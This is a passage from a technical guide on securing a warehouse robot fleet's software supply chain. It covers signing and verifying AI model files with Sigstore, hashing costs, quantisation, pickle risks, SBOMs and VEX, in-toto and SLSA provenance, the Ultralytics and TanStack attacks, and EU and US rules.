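
To verify the model, the robot first checks the signature and who made it. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the signed list of hashes.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| One byte of config.json | Verification fails because that file's hash differs |
| An extra file | Verification fails, unless the operator has told the tool to ignore unsigned files |
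| A missing file | Verification fails because the manifest lists a file that is not there |
| Two files with their names swapped | Verification fails because the hashes no longer match the paths |
| An altered file, with its new hash written into the manifest | Verification fails because the signature no longer matches the manifest |

In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting config.json from a signed model produces the message "Signature mismatch". That wording can mislead an operator, because the signature is intact but a file is missing. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, a later version of the tool added details about the cause of the mismatch.

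The same notes introduce the option to ignore unsigned files, which is risky on a robot because an attacker could add a file that the loading software picks up automatically, such as an extra adapter. Excluding a few named paths is safer. IBM's *Signature verification* does this for the folder where the version control program Git keeps its records.

*Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects*, a note by the tool's developers, warns that a custom verifier can miss a renamed, swapped or deleted file if it only checks whether each file's hash is somewhere in the list. The verifier has to compare complete lists of paths and hashes, in both directions.

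### Choosing who signs, and with which key

The format works with ordinary keys, certificates, keys in hardware modules, and Sigstore, according to the signing tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). Sigstore is an open-source signing service that spares developers from managing a long-lived private key.

| Method | What the signer has to protect | What the robot needs | Main drawback |
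|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own key | The private key, ideally in an HSM | The public key | If the key is stolen, every robot needs a new one |
| The organisation's certificates | The signing key and the certificate authority | The authority's certificate | Someone has to run the authority and deal with expiry |
| Public Sigstore | The login account | The expected identity, the login provider and Sigstore's public keys | Signing needs the internet and leaves a public record |
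| Private Sigstore | The login accounts and the Sigstore servers | The same, with the private service's keys | Outsiders cannot watch the log |

With public Sigstore, a developer signs in through a provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The signing tool creates a temporary key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to the developer's account. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) gives ten minutes as a typical lifetime for this certificate. The tool signs the manifest, sends the signature and certificate to a public log, and no longer needs the private key. An automated training system can use its own identity instead of a person's login.

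The robot has to check whose identity is in the certificate. Anyone with a Google account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so a verifier that accepts every valid signature would also accept a model signed by an attacker. The tool therefore requires the operator to specify both the expected identity and the login provider.

### How a signature outlasts its ten-minute certificate

Unlike a connection, a model's signature has to remain useful for years, so the robot needs to check the log for evidence that the developer signed the model while the certificate was valid.

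The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but should not change or remove old ones. It arranges the hashes of its entries in a tree, like the hash tree that protects a robot's system partition. When it accepts an entry, it returns the time and a proof that the entry is in the tree. The proof contains the neighbouring hashes on the path from the entry to the top. For a log with a billion entries, that is about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

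The robot recomputes the top hash from the entry and the proof, checks that it matches the one the log signed, and confirms that the recorded time falls within the ten minutes. A thief who finds the temporary key the next day can still sign with it, but cannot get a log entry dated the day before without also controlling the log.

Publishers can also use the log to find signatures they did not make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model in the company's name. The signature would be valid, but the entry would be visible to anyone monitoring the log. If nobody at the company monitors it, the insider may go unnoticed.

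A fleet owner who signs models with their own keys does not have this record. If a thief steals the signing key in March, the owner cannot tell a genuine February signature from one the thief backdated, and has to sign every model again with a new key. A private Sigstore service keeps a log, but the same organisation runs both the authority and the log, so an intruder who controls both could forge an old entry.

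Sources differ on what an offline site loses. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, recommends keys or certificates for isolated sites, arguing that checking a Sigstore signature requires access to its public services. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that verification runs entirely offline and adds about 6 milliseconds to hashing time. Both can be right if the site has already stored Sigstore's public keys, since the signature file contains the proof from the log. The site would still have to import new keys when Sigstore changes them, and it could not sign models through the public service.

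The simplest arrangement for the warehouse is to check each model twice, with different keys. When a new model arrives, a server with internet access verifies the publisher's signature. The owner then tests the model and signs the approved files with a key in an HSM. The robots accept only the owner's signature, so they don't need Sigstore's keys or a list of publishers.

Sigstore signs with P-256 by default, and the tool's documentation uses the same curve in its example of creating a key. Given the December 2026 warnings about 256-bit curves, P-384 is a better choice for a key that robots will trust for years. The tool accepts P-384 keys, including those stored in hardware modules.

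### Hashing 14 GB

Checking the signature takes milliseconds, so nearly all the time goes into hashing the files. Kliukovkin measured this with 14 GB of data on a cloud server with eight virtual processors:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Download without a check | 190.3 seconds |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 seconds |
| Download, then hash | 203.6 seconds |

Hashing during the download added almost no time because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. The separate pass took 13.3 seconds, or just over 1 GB a second, but the server had 32 GB of memory, so much of the file was probably still in memory when the hashing began. With 140 GB of data, the server had to read from the disk again, and the speed fell to 118 MB a second. A robot that has just been switched on must also read its model from disk. If its disk were that slow, hashing a 14 GB model would take about two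 minutes.

Other measurements differ widely. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report up to 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion parameters on an ordinary processor. At 32 bits per parameter, that is about 250 MB a second, or nearly a minute for 14 GB. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a 14 GB model in 0.88 seconds, but on a server with 128 virtual processors. They divided large files into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, hashed the chunks in parallel and then hashed the list of results:

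H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

Here ‖ means joining the values end to end. The result differs from an ordinary hash of the file, and the signer and the robot must use the same chunk size for their hashes to match. A robot's computer will be much slower than that server, so builders should time the check on the robot.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking a model's signature right after download and ideally again just before loading, so that the check happens as close as possible to the model's use. The check at download catches a bad file while the robot still has its old model and can keep working. The check at load catches any later change to the file on disk. Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking before every use, partly because insiders can tamper with models, as an intern did at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

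For a robot that starts once a day, even a one-minute check at load is acceptable. The robot has to read all 14 GB then anyway, so the software can hash the data in the same pass, as long as the model doesn't control anything until the check is complete. Gan and Ghodsi's system hashes the weights as they reach the graphics processor, up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor. But it uses different hash constructions, so the signer has to produce matching hashes.

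A model's files are often loaded some time after they are checked. If one program verifies them and another opens them a minute later, an intruder can replace a file in between. Kliukovkin describes a related problem in data centres, where a model server can restart and reload its files without repeating the check. On a robot, only the update program should be able to write to the model's directory, and the check should run every time the model's process starts. Neither measure stops an attacker from altering the weights in memory after loading.

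Builders also need to decide what happens if the check fails to run. Kliukovkin's design blocks the model after any error, including a missing signature or a crashed verifier, because an attacker who can alter the model can usually delete its signature too. The design also has a warning-only mode, which Kliukovkin considers useful for a limited trial but not a security control. Blocking lets an attacker keep a robot out of service by damaging one file. Storing a signed copy of the previous model in a separate place reduces this risk.

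Rollback attacks work on models as they do on firmware. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still described support for extra fields in the format, such as the model's version, as future work. A fleet that already uses TUF can list the hash of each approved manifest in its targets file, with a version number, and have the robots refuse anything older than their minimum version.

### When a robot compresses its own model

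Quantisation stores each of a model's parameters with fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, the warehouse's model shrinks from 14 GB to about 3.5 GB, plus some scaling data. If each robot downloads the full model and quantises it locally, the publisher's signature covers the downloaded file but not the quantised version that the robot runs.

The owner often can't calculate the compressed file's hash in advance, even though every robot starts with the same weights. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) quantised the same model on an ARM computer and an x86 computer with default settings, and got different results for three of the four formats they tried. The program calculates expressions such as a·b + c. Some processors combine the multiplication and addition and round once at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. The resulting tiny differences can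 change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. A compiler setting that turns off the combined operation made all four formats match, with no measurable effect on the quality of the one model they tested.

Liu and Tsai also examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained a usable file, none recorded everything needed to recreate that file exactly, partly because GGUF has no place to record how the quantising program was built. The researchers still recreated at least three of the files by trying likely settings. They also looked more closely at eight files from one publisher and, after working out two missing details, recreated seven on x86 and five on ARM.

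The owner should therefore quantise the model once, test the compressed version and sign it. This also reduces the fleet's downloads from 2.8 TB to about 700 GB. A robot could sign a file it has quantised itself, but the signature would only show which robot produced the file, and an intruder with root access could make the robot sign a different one. The same applies to compiling a model for a particular graphics processor. If this has to be done on a robot, the owner can compile the model on one test robot, sign the result and send it to identical robots.

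When someone other than the original developer compresses a model, their signature shows who published the file, but not that it came from the original weights. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes a signed record that would link the compressed file to those weights and state how much error each layer may have. Liu and Tsai warn that a small, targeted change could stay within such limits. They recommend recreating the file and comparing hashes, which requires the publisher to disclose every setting.

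### Model files that run code when loaded

Some model formats contain instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, a Python format that many older PyTorch models use, stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and these can call almost any function on the computer. A malicious model can therefore open a connection to an attacker while it is loading.

| Format | What it contains | Can loading it run code? |
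|---|---|---|
| Pickle, often with the ending .pt, .pth or .bin | Python objects and instructions for rebuilding them | Yes, unless the loader restricts the instructions |
| Safetensors | Names, shapes and numbers | Not by design |
| GGUF | Numbers, settings and often a text template | Not by design, but the software has to interpret the template |
| ONNX | A network of standard operations with its weights | Not by design, but some models need extra code libraries |
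| Python files supplied with a model | Custom code for the model | Yes, if the operator allows it |

Even a file that contains no code can exploit a bug in the software that reads it. Safetensors has the smallest risk of the formats in the table because it is simple.

A valid signature doesn't make a pickle file safe. The publisher may be malicious, or may have signed a file that an intruder had already altered on the training machine. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a report of more than a hundred cases of malware on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and also cite attacks on services that convert models to safer formats. The people who uploaded the malware could have signed it. A valid signature also doesn't rule out harmful behaviour hidden in the weights.

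CoSAI suggests separate rules for such cases, for example that an organisation accepts no pickle files, signed or not. An owner who needs a model that comes in pickle format can convert it to Safetensors on an isolated computer, test it and sign the converted version. The signing tool reads a model's files as plain bytes, so it can check a pickle file without running it, but software that loads the model before verifying it may already have run an attacker's code.

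### Who signs models today

NVIDIA was the first large publisher to sign its models routinely. Since March 2025 it has signed all its own models in NGC, its public catalogue. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from the same service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so owners should download the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and keep that copy.

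NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it. CoSAI recommends also signing models as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication.

Version 1.0 of the signing tool came out in April 2025. At the time, neither Hugging Face nor Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, showed whether an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In mid-2025 the security company HiddenLayer, which helped develop the format, reported that Google was working on a prototype. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

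The only available measurement covers an older method, in which publishers sign their Hugging Face uploads with GPG, a long-established signing program. Two studies from 2023 and 2024, cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues, found that fewer than 2% of models used it. Both studies came before OMS, so the share of models with any kind of signature may be higher today. Most robot builders who start from a public model will probably still find no signature. The owner's own signature can then show only that the model has not changed since the owner first downloaded it.

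CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for organisations:

| Level | What the organisation does | What this means for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs each model as a set of files | Robots refuse altered models |
| 2 | Links each signature to those of the models it came from | The owner can trace an adapter or a compressed version to its original |
| 3 | Adds signed details of training and testing, and enforces rules on them automatically | Robots load only models that passed the required tests |

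The first level stops most tampering with files and needs only the existing tool. The third depends on provenance records, which few publishers provide.

### The case for signing every public model

In a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that public models carry serious supply-chain risks that attackers already exploit, and that publishers should sign models and record the signatures in a public log. They also propose a way for developers to commit to their training data, so that they could later prove whether an item was in it without revealing the rest.

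The paper considers three objections: that other problems are more urgent, that the tools change too quickly to settle on a method, and that signing takes too much computing time. The measurements are a convincing answer to the third. Signing added about half a second per model beyond the time spent hashing, and Kliukovkin's later tests show that hashing during a download can add almost no time. The researchers reply to the second objection that the sites that host models can add signing, so it doesn't have to be built into every training framework. That seems reasonable, since the format treats all models as files.

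The objection about urgency is harder to dismiss. Signing helps when an attacker replaces a trustworthy publisher's model, but it does not stop someone from uploading malware under their own name or under a name that resembles a well-known company's. The paper gives evidence that attackers could replace publishers' models. Researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, some of which could have let an attacker upload models to other people's accounts. But the paper also suggests that hosting sites could provide the login for signing. If a leaked token were enough to sign as well as upload, the attacker's model would have a valid signature, and the publisher would have to notice the entry in the log.

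Robot owners have a stronger reason to sign models than the public sites do, because they know exactly which models their robots should run and can reject everything else.

### Changing one byte

The tester needs a parked robot with its motors disabled, because a failed test means the robot is running an altered model. After each change, the tester restarts the model's process, since a model already in memory doesn't change when its files on disk do. The tester restores the original files before the next test.

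If the tester damages the structure of config.json, the software may reject the file as unreadable, even without checking its signature. The tester should instead change one digit of a number, such as the speed scale. In the adapter, the tester should change a byte in the weights, not the header. Both files will then still load normally on a robot that doesn't verify them.

| What the tester does | What should happen | Likely fault if it doesn't |
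|---|---|---|
| Start the unaltered model | It loads | The set-up is broken, so later refusals prove nothing |
| Change one digit in config.json | Loading fails and the robot raises an alarm | The signature covers only the weights, or the robot checks only at download |
| Change one byte in the adapter | Loading fails | The robot loads the adapter from a directory outside the signed one |
| Add an unsigned file | Loading fails | The verifier ignores unsigned files |
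| Delete model.sig | Loading fails | The robot treats a missing signature as a warning |
| Alter the model and sign it with the tester's own key or account | Loading fails | The robot checks the signature but not who made it |
| Install an older model with its valid signature | Loading fails | Nothing ties the signature to a minimum version |
| Restore the original files | The model loads again | The robot needs a technician after every failed check |

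## Bills of materials and records of how software was built

A signature on a firmware image or a model doesn't show what the file contains. When researchers announce a flaw in a widely used library, the owner of 200 robots has to find out which of them contain that library. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of components. If the list is complete, the owner can use it to find the affected robots in minutes. A provenance record is a signed statement of how, where and from what source someone built the software, which helps the owner check whether an intruder tampered with the process.

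Robot software comes from many people. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) counted 5,322 ROS-related GitHub repositories with 3,636 owners, and only 76 carried an official mark. Ready-made ROS software packages from outside the major verified publishers accounted for 7.6 million of 74.7 million downloads. The researchers stress that this doesn't make such software malicious. But a robot's owner can hardly keep track of it all from memory.

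### What an SBOM lists

Suppose the robots' camera driver uses a library for decoding images, here called libframe. Their entries in an SBOM might look like this, with shortened hashes:

```
{ "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    { "type": "library", "bom-ref": "camera-driver",
      "name": "camera-driver", "version": "3.2.0",
      "supplier": { "name": "Example Robotics" },
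      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e09..." }],
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
      "purl": "pkg:generic/camera-driver@3.2.0" },
    { "type": "library", "bom-ref": "libframe",
      "name": "libframe", "version": "2.3.0",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b84f52..." }],
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "MIT" } }],
      "purl": "pkg:generic/libframe@2.3.0" } ],
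  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "camera-driver", "dependsOn": ["libframe"] } ] }
```

The line marked "purl" is a package URL, a standard way of writing a component's name, version and origin so that software can look the component up in databases of flaws. The last part records that the driver needs libframe. Without that record, the owner would know that libframe is on the robot but not which program uses it.

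This example is in CycloneDX, a format from the security foundation OWASP. The other main format is the Linux Foundation's SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), which began as a way to track software licences. Both can hold everything above, but SPDX lists the product itself among its dependencies, while CycloneDX keeps it in a separate section. Owners will probably receive both formats from suppliers, so they should choose an inventory system that reads both.

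In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced the US government's 2021 list of what an SBOM should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 data fields, up from seven. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, the author's signature, the tool that produced it and the development stage at which it was made. The other eight describe each component's producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm. The SBOM should cover dependencies of dependencies to any depth, and its author should say whether a missing item is unknown or deliberately withheld. Every new software version needs a new SBOM.

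CISA wants recipients of a software bill of materials to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't listed. The guidance provides no way to check whether a supplier meets this demanding standard, as TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* notes. CISA treats accuracy as outside the document's scope, but suggests analysing the finished software for components the list omits.

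### Before, during or after the build

A tool can produce an SBOM at different stages, and the result depends on what it can see at that point.

| Made from | How the tool works | What it tends to miss | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Reads the files in which developers declare dependencies | Libraries from the operating system, code that someone copied in by hand, and anything the build adds | Anyone with the source |
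| The build | Records what the compiler and packaging tools use | The contents of ready-made binaries, and files that someone adds later | The maker |
| The finished image | Reads the list of installed packages and looks for traces of known libraries | Libraries compiled into another program, especially if the build removed their names | The maker or the owner |

A list made from source can also include test tools that never reach the robot. For robots, the most serious omission is compiled-in libraries. C++ developers often build a small library directly into a navigation program, and the finished file may then not contain the library's name or version. The maker should therefore produce the SBOM during the build. The owner can scan the finished image independently and ask the maker to explain any differences.

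### How far the tools agree

In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three common tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and compared each tool's output with the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency.

| Tool | Share of JavaScript packages found | Share of Rust packages found |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
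| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The low JavaScript figures overstate the problem because Syft and Trivy usually leave out packages that developers need only for building and testing. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed at runtime and none of the 4,930 needed for development. A flaw in a test tool rarely endangers a robot, but malware in the tool can infect the build.

The results were more worrying without a lockfile, when Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM and cdxgen found only 3.2% of the Rust packages. An inventory system that searches an empty SBOM for a vulnerable package will report that the robot is unaffected, so it should reject any SBOM with implausibly few components. None of the three tools filled in the supplier, which the US list has required in some form since 2021.

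Most ROS 2 nodes are written in C++ or Python, and the tools agree even less on packages in those languages. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six tools on 3,287 repositories. On average, pairs of tools agreed on 7.84% of packages in C and C++ projects, 10.09% in Python and 12.77% in Java. In a repeat of the experiment a year later, the average tool agreed with its own earlier version on only about half of the packages. Fewer than 20% of the licences were correct. Yet every tool filled in all the fields that the formats themselves require, which the paper calls a "dangerous illusion of completeness".

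The six tools serve different purposes, and two can disagree because one includes test code, so these percentages are not error rates. They do show that an owner cannot swap one tool for another and expect the same list. It is safer to choose one tool, pin its version, and check its output against a few components known to be in the image. Results were worst for C and C++ because the tools depend heavily on package managers' records, and those languages have no package manager that everyone uses.

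Attackers can also exploit an SBOM tool's reliance on declared dependencies. The literature review *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) describes parser confusion, in which an attacker writes a project file that the SBOM tool reads differently from the program that installs the software. The SBOM then omits a component that is installed on the robot.

### From an announced flaw to a list of robots

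Suppose researchers announce that a malformed image can make libframe run an attacker's code. The flaw is in versions 2.0 to 2.3, and version 2.4 fixes it. The 200 robots run three firmware versions, and the owner starts by searching their SBOMs.

| Firmware | Robots | libframe version | Match? | Can an attacker reach the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.9.4 | No | The flaw isn't there |
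| 11 | 60 | 2.3.0 | Yes | Yes, the camera driver accepts images from the network |
| 12 | 120 | 2.3.2 | Yes | No, the maker built the library without the faulty decoder |

The match gives 180 robots, but the maker's firmware needs updating on only 60 of them. The owner has also installed a parcel-scanning program on 12 of the robots with version 12, and that program includes its own copy of libframe 2.2.1. The maker's SBOM cannot list that copy, so the owner can find it only by keeping an SBOM for the added program and a register of which robots run it. Including these robots raises the number affected to 72.

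Deciding whether an attacker can reach a flaw takes more skill than matching names. An analyst can trace which functions call the faulty code, but ROS 2 can load parts of a program by name while the program is running, and a tool that reads only the code may miss calls made this way. If the analyst is unsure, the owner should treat the robot as affected.

The decision belongs in a VEX statement (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a machine-readable note on whether a known flaw affects a product. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) generated VEX files as a complement to existing SBOMs. A statement can give one of four answers: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. In simplified form, the maker's statement for version 12 might be:

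```
vulnerability:  CVE-2026-XXXXX (libframe image decoder)
product:        robot firmware 12
status:         not_affected
justification:  vulnerable_code_not_present
timestamp:      2026-12-05T09:30:00Z
```

The justification matters as much as the status. Anyone with the software image can check that the vulnerable code is absent, but a claim that the code is present and never runs depends on analysis and may stop being true when the owner adds a program or changes a setting. Each statement should therefore apply to only one version. The maker should also sign it, because someone who can forge a "not affected" statement can persuade the owner to leave a flaw unpatched.

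The owner can now choose what to update:

1. Block images from outside the robots' own network, which protects the 60 robots with version 11 until they have new firmware.
2. Rebuild the parcel-scanning program with libframe 2.4 and install it on the 12 robots that use it. Their firmware can stay as it is.
3. Move the 60 robots to version 12 in the usual stages, starting with those that people outside the company can get near.
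4. Leave the other 108 robots with version 12 alone, and record the VEX statement so that nobody investigates them again next week.
5. Do nothing about libframe on the 20 robots with version 10, but check why they are two versions behind, since they may lack other fixes.

### Bills of materials for AI models

An ordinary SBOM may list the library that runs the control model and leave out the model. An AI bill of materials adds the model and what went into it. For the warehouse's model it would need at least these entries:

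| Entry | What to record | What the owner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Publisher, version and hash | Find every robot with a model derived from it if the publisher withdraws it |
| Datasets | Name, version, source and, if possible, hash | Find models trained on data that turns out to be poisoned or unlawful |
| Fine-tuning | Data, settings, code version and resulting adapter | Repeat the training without a bad dataset |
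| Licences | Terms of the base model and of each dataset | Check that the terms allow commercial use in robots |

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries and the EU published minimum elements for AI software bills of materials (G7, 2026). The elements cover models, datasets, software components, providers, licences and dependencies, according to CyberMaterial's *CISA Releases AI SBOM Guidance*. The guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help organisations meet some duties under the EU AI Act. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the agencies call a bill of materials "not sufficient" for security and want organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Making that connection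 is harder for models than for software libraries, because hardly anyone publishes advisories about faulty datasets in a form that a scanner can read.

Public models rarely come with enough information to fill in the table. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Completeness scores averaged 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. A licence appeared in 73.14% of the lists, at least one dataset in 39.35% and technical limitations in 16.74%. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained meaningful information.

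Some of the gaps probably come from the generator rather than the publishers. It found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 models, although many publishers describe this in ordinary prose. The researchers acknowledge that its extraction rules may have influenced the results. The sample also consists mostly of text generators, so the figures are weak evidence about robot control models. Still, for about three in five of these models, an owner who hears that a dataset is poisoned could not tell from the list whether the model had used it. Where a list does name datasets, outsiders cannot easily confirm that it names all of them.

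The owner can at least keep a full record of in-house fine-tuning, and should mark the base model's datasets as unknown if the publisher doesn't disclose them. It is best to produce this record automatically during training, so nobody has to reconstruct the details from memory later. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a tool that does this and signs the result.

### Recording the build with in-toto

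An SBOM made by an honest maker can be accurate and still describe an image that an intruder altered during the build. in-toto, the framework whose layout the model-signing format uses, was designed to make such alterations visible:

1. The head of the project signs a plan. It lists the steps, such as review, compile and package, says whose key may sign each one, and sets which files pass from one step to the next.
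2. The person or machine that carries out a step signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in and came out.
3. A verifier checks the signatures against the plan, then checks that the files leaving each step are the same as those entering the next.

If someone replaces a source file between review and compilation, the hashes no longer match. Many projects keep only a single record, for the build step. For firmware version 12, that record would contain the image's hash, the identity of the build service, the source repository and exact revision, and the build settings. The owner's server has to compare these with the values it expects, because a valid signature alone is not enough reason to accept a record, just as a valid Sigstore identity alone is not enough.

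How far to trust such a record depends on the build service. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification, grades this in levels:

| Build level | What the maker has to provide | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | Anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service that signs the record | One build may interfere with another, or reach the signing credentials |
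| 3 | Builds isolated from each other and from the signing credentials | The service faithfully builds malicious source code |

The Source Track, a newer part of the specification, partly addresses the last weakness by recording who changed the source code and whether the required reviews took place. As with models, the owner's server can do these checks before signing the approved files for the robots.

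### Ultralytics: what the records revealed

In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for detecting objects in camera images. The first, version 8.3.41, was available for more than 12 hours, and the second for one hour, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The other two followed on 7 December.

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site that distributes the package, had provenance records for the first two versions. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that these records showed the packages had come through the project's own automated release process. That narrowed the search for the malicious code to the source and anything the build added. Investigators traced it to a cache of files that the release process reused from earlier runs. The later two versions had no provenance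 records and no matching activity in the source repository. The attacker had uploaded them directly with an old access token that nobody had revoked.

Ultralytics' chief executive said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Socket's *Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* reports that William Woodruff, whose company helped build that system, pointed to the valid records on the compromised packages, and PyPI also rejected the claim. The evidence supports them, because the system recorded the first build correctly and was never meant to guarantee that the code was harmless.

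A robot maker that refused packages without a provenance record would have blocked the second pair of releases but installed the first. An SBOM would have listed version 8.3.41 without any warning, but it would have made the affected robots easy to find afterwards. Waiting a few days before adopting any new release would have blocked all four, but it would also delay urgent fixes. Makers should also pin each dependency to an exact version and hash, as PyPI advises, so that a new release can't enter a build unnoticed.

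### TanStack: valid records on 84 malicious packages

A similar attack on 11 May 2026 hit TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries for building web pages, which could include a robot fleet's control screens. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how it worked:

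1. The attacker proposed a change to the project. A badly configured test process ran the proposed code with the project's own access rights.
2. That code placed altered files in a cache that the release process would later use.
3. When the release process loaded them, the attacker's code read its temporary login token from memory and published the packages with it.

All 84 carried valid provenance records naming the correct repository, release process and branch, so a check for the expected builder would have passed. The token was short-lived, but the attacker used it immediately. The malware later infected more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

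Several reports said the records met SLSA's level 3. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* shows that StepSecurity was among the companies that described them this way. SLSA replies that the records produced by default by npm, the JavaScript package site, reach only level 2, and that level 3 forbids both the shared cache and the access to the token. SLSA has an interest in defending its own levels, but the attack depended on things level 3 rules out. A buyer who sees "level 3" in a supplier's brochure should ask which build service produced the record and who assessed it.

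A much simpler check could also have caught this attack. Both release runs produced packages even though they ended with the status "failed". According to SLSA, an alert on that combination could have revealed the attack within minutes.

### Building it twice

A build is reproducible if compiling the same source with the same tools and settings always produces an identical file. Someone else can then rebuild the software on separate machines and compare hashes. In both of these attacks, the malicious code entered through a cache on the original build service, so a clean rebuild from the public source would have produced a different file.

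Getting identical files takes work because compilers may insert the date or a folder name, and packaging tools may store files in whatever order the disk returns them. Makers have to fix each of these, and should compare images before adding signatures. A rebuild cannot detect malicious code that a trusted maintainer put in the source or that came from an infected library both builders downloaded, because both images will contain it.

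Owners cannot rebuild most robot firmware because it is not open source. The maker can instead build it on two servers with different administrators and have the HSM sign the image only if the two hashes match. Unlike requiring two human approvers, this check stops an intruder on one server from getting an altered image approved. The method works less well for AI models, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time and training seldom produces exactly the same weights twice.

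### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, including most commercial robots. Since 11 September 2026, their makers have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security, even for robots sold before that date. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available.

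The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to handle flaws and provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. They must also include an SBOM in the technical documentation. It has to cover at least the top-level dependencies, which is far less than CISA recommends. In the example, the firmware depends on the camera driver and the driver depends on libframe, so an SBOM that names the driver but omits libframe could still comply. Makers must show the SBOM to the authorities on request but need not give it to customers, so a buyer who wants a complete SBOM should require one in the contract.

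In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, which would build on the platform for this Act. The proposal would not change the Act's dates.

The United States has no general rule that robot makers must supply an SBOM, but makers of connected medical devices, such as surgical robots, must include one when they apply for approval. CISA's 2026 guidance creates no new duty. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a rule that required federal agencies to obtain signed declarations from software suppliers confirming that the suppliers followed secure development practices. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and may still ask for a declaration or an SBOM. Some programmes have stricter requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) says that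 companies interested in the Golden Dome missile defence programme will need component-level lists from their whole supply chain.

### Naming a library and starting the clock

In a timed exercise, someone outside the software team names a library and asks for a complete list of the robots that contain it, with each robot's serial number, firmware version and location. Logging in to 200 robots for ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours. With SBOMs in a searchable register, the first list should take minutes, and an hour is a reasonable limit for the whole exercise, including checking the owner's own programs.

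A fast answer can still be wrong, so the tester should choose libraries whose locations are already known and repeat the test with different kinds of libraries.

| Library to name | Correct answer | Likely fault if the list is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A common system library | Every robot | Some SBOMs are empty or missing |
| A library compiled into the navigation program | Every robot with that version of the program | The maker scanned the finished image and didn't record the build |
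| A library that only the parcel-scanning program uses | The 12 robots that run it | The owner keeps SBOMs only for the maker's firmware |
| The control model's base model | Every robot with a model derived from it | The register covers software but not models |
| A library that no robot contains | No robots | The search matches similar names |

Finally, the tester directly inspects ten robots, five on the list and five not on it. At least one of them has been in storage, because the register may still show firmware that someone meant to install on such a robot before it was switched off.

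## Remote attestation: proving what a robot is running

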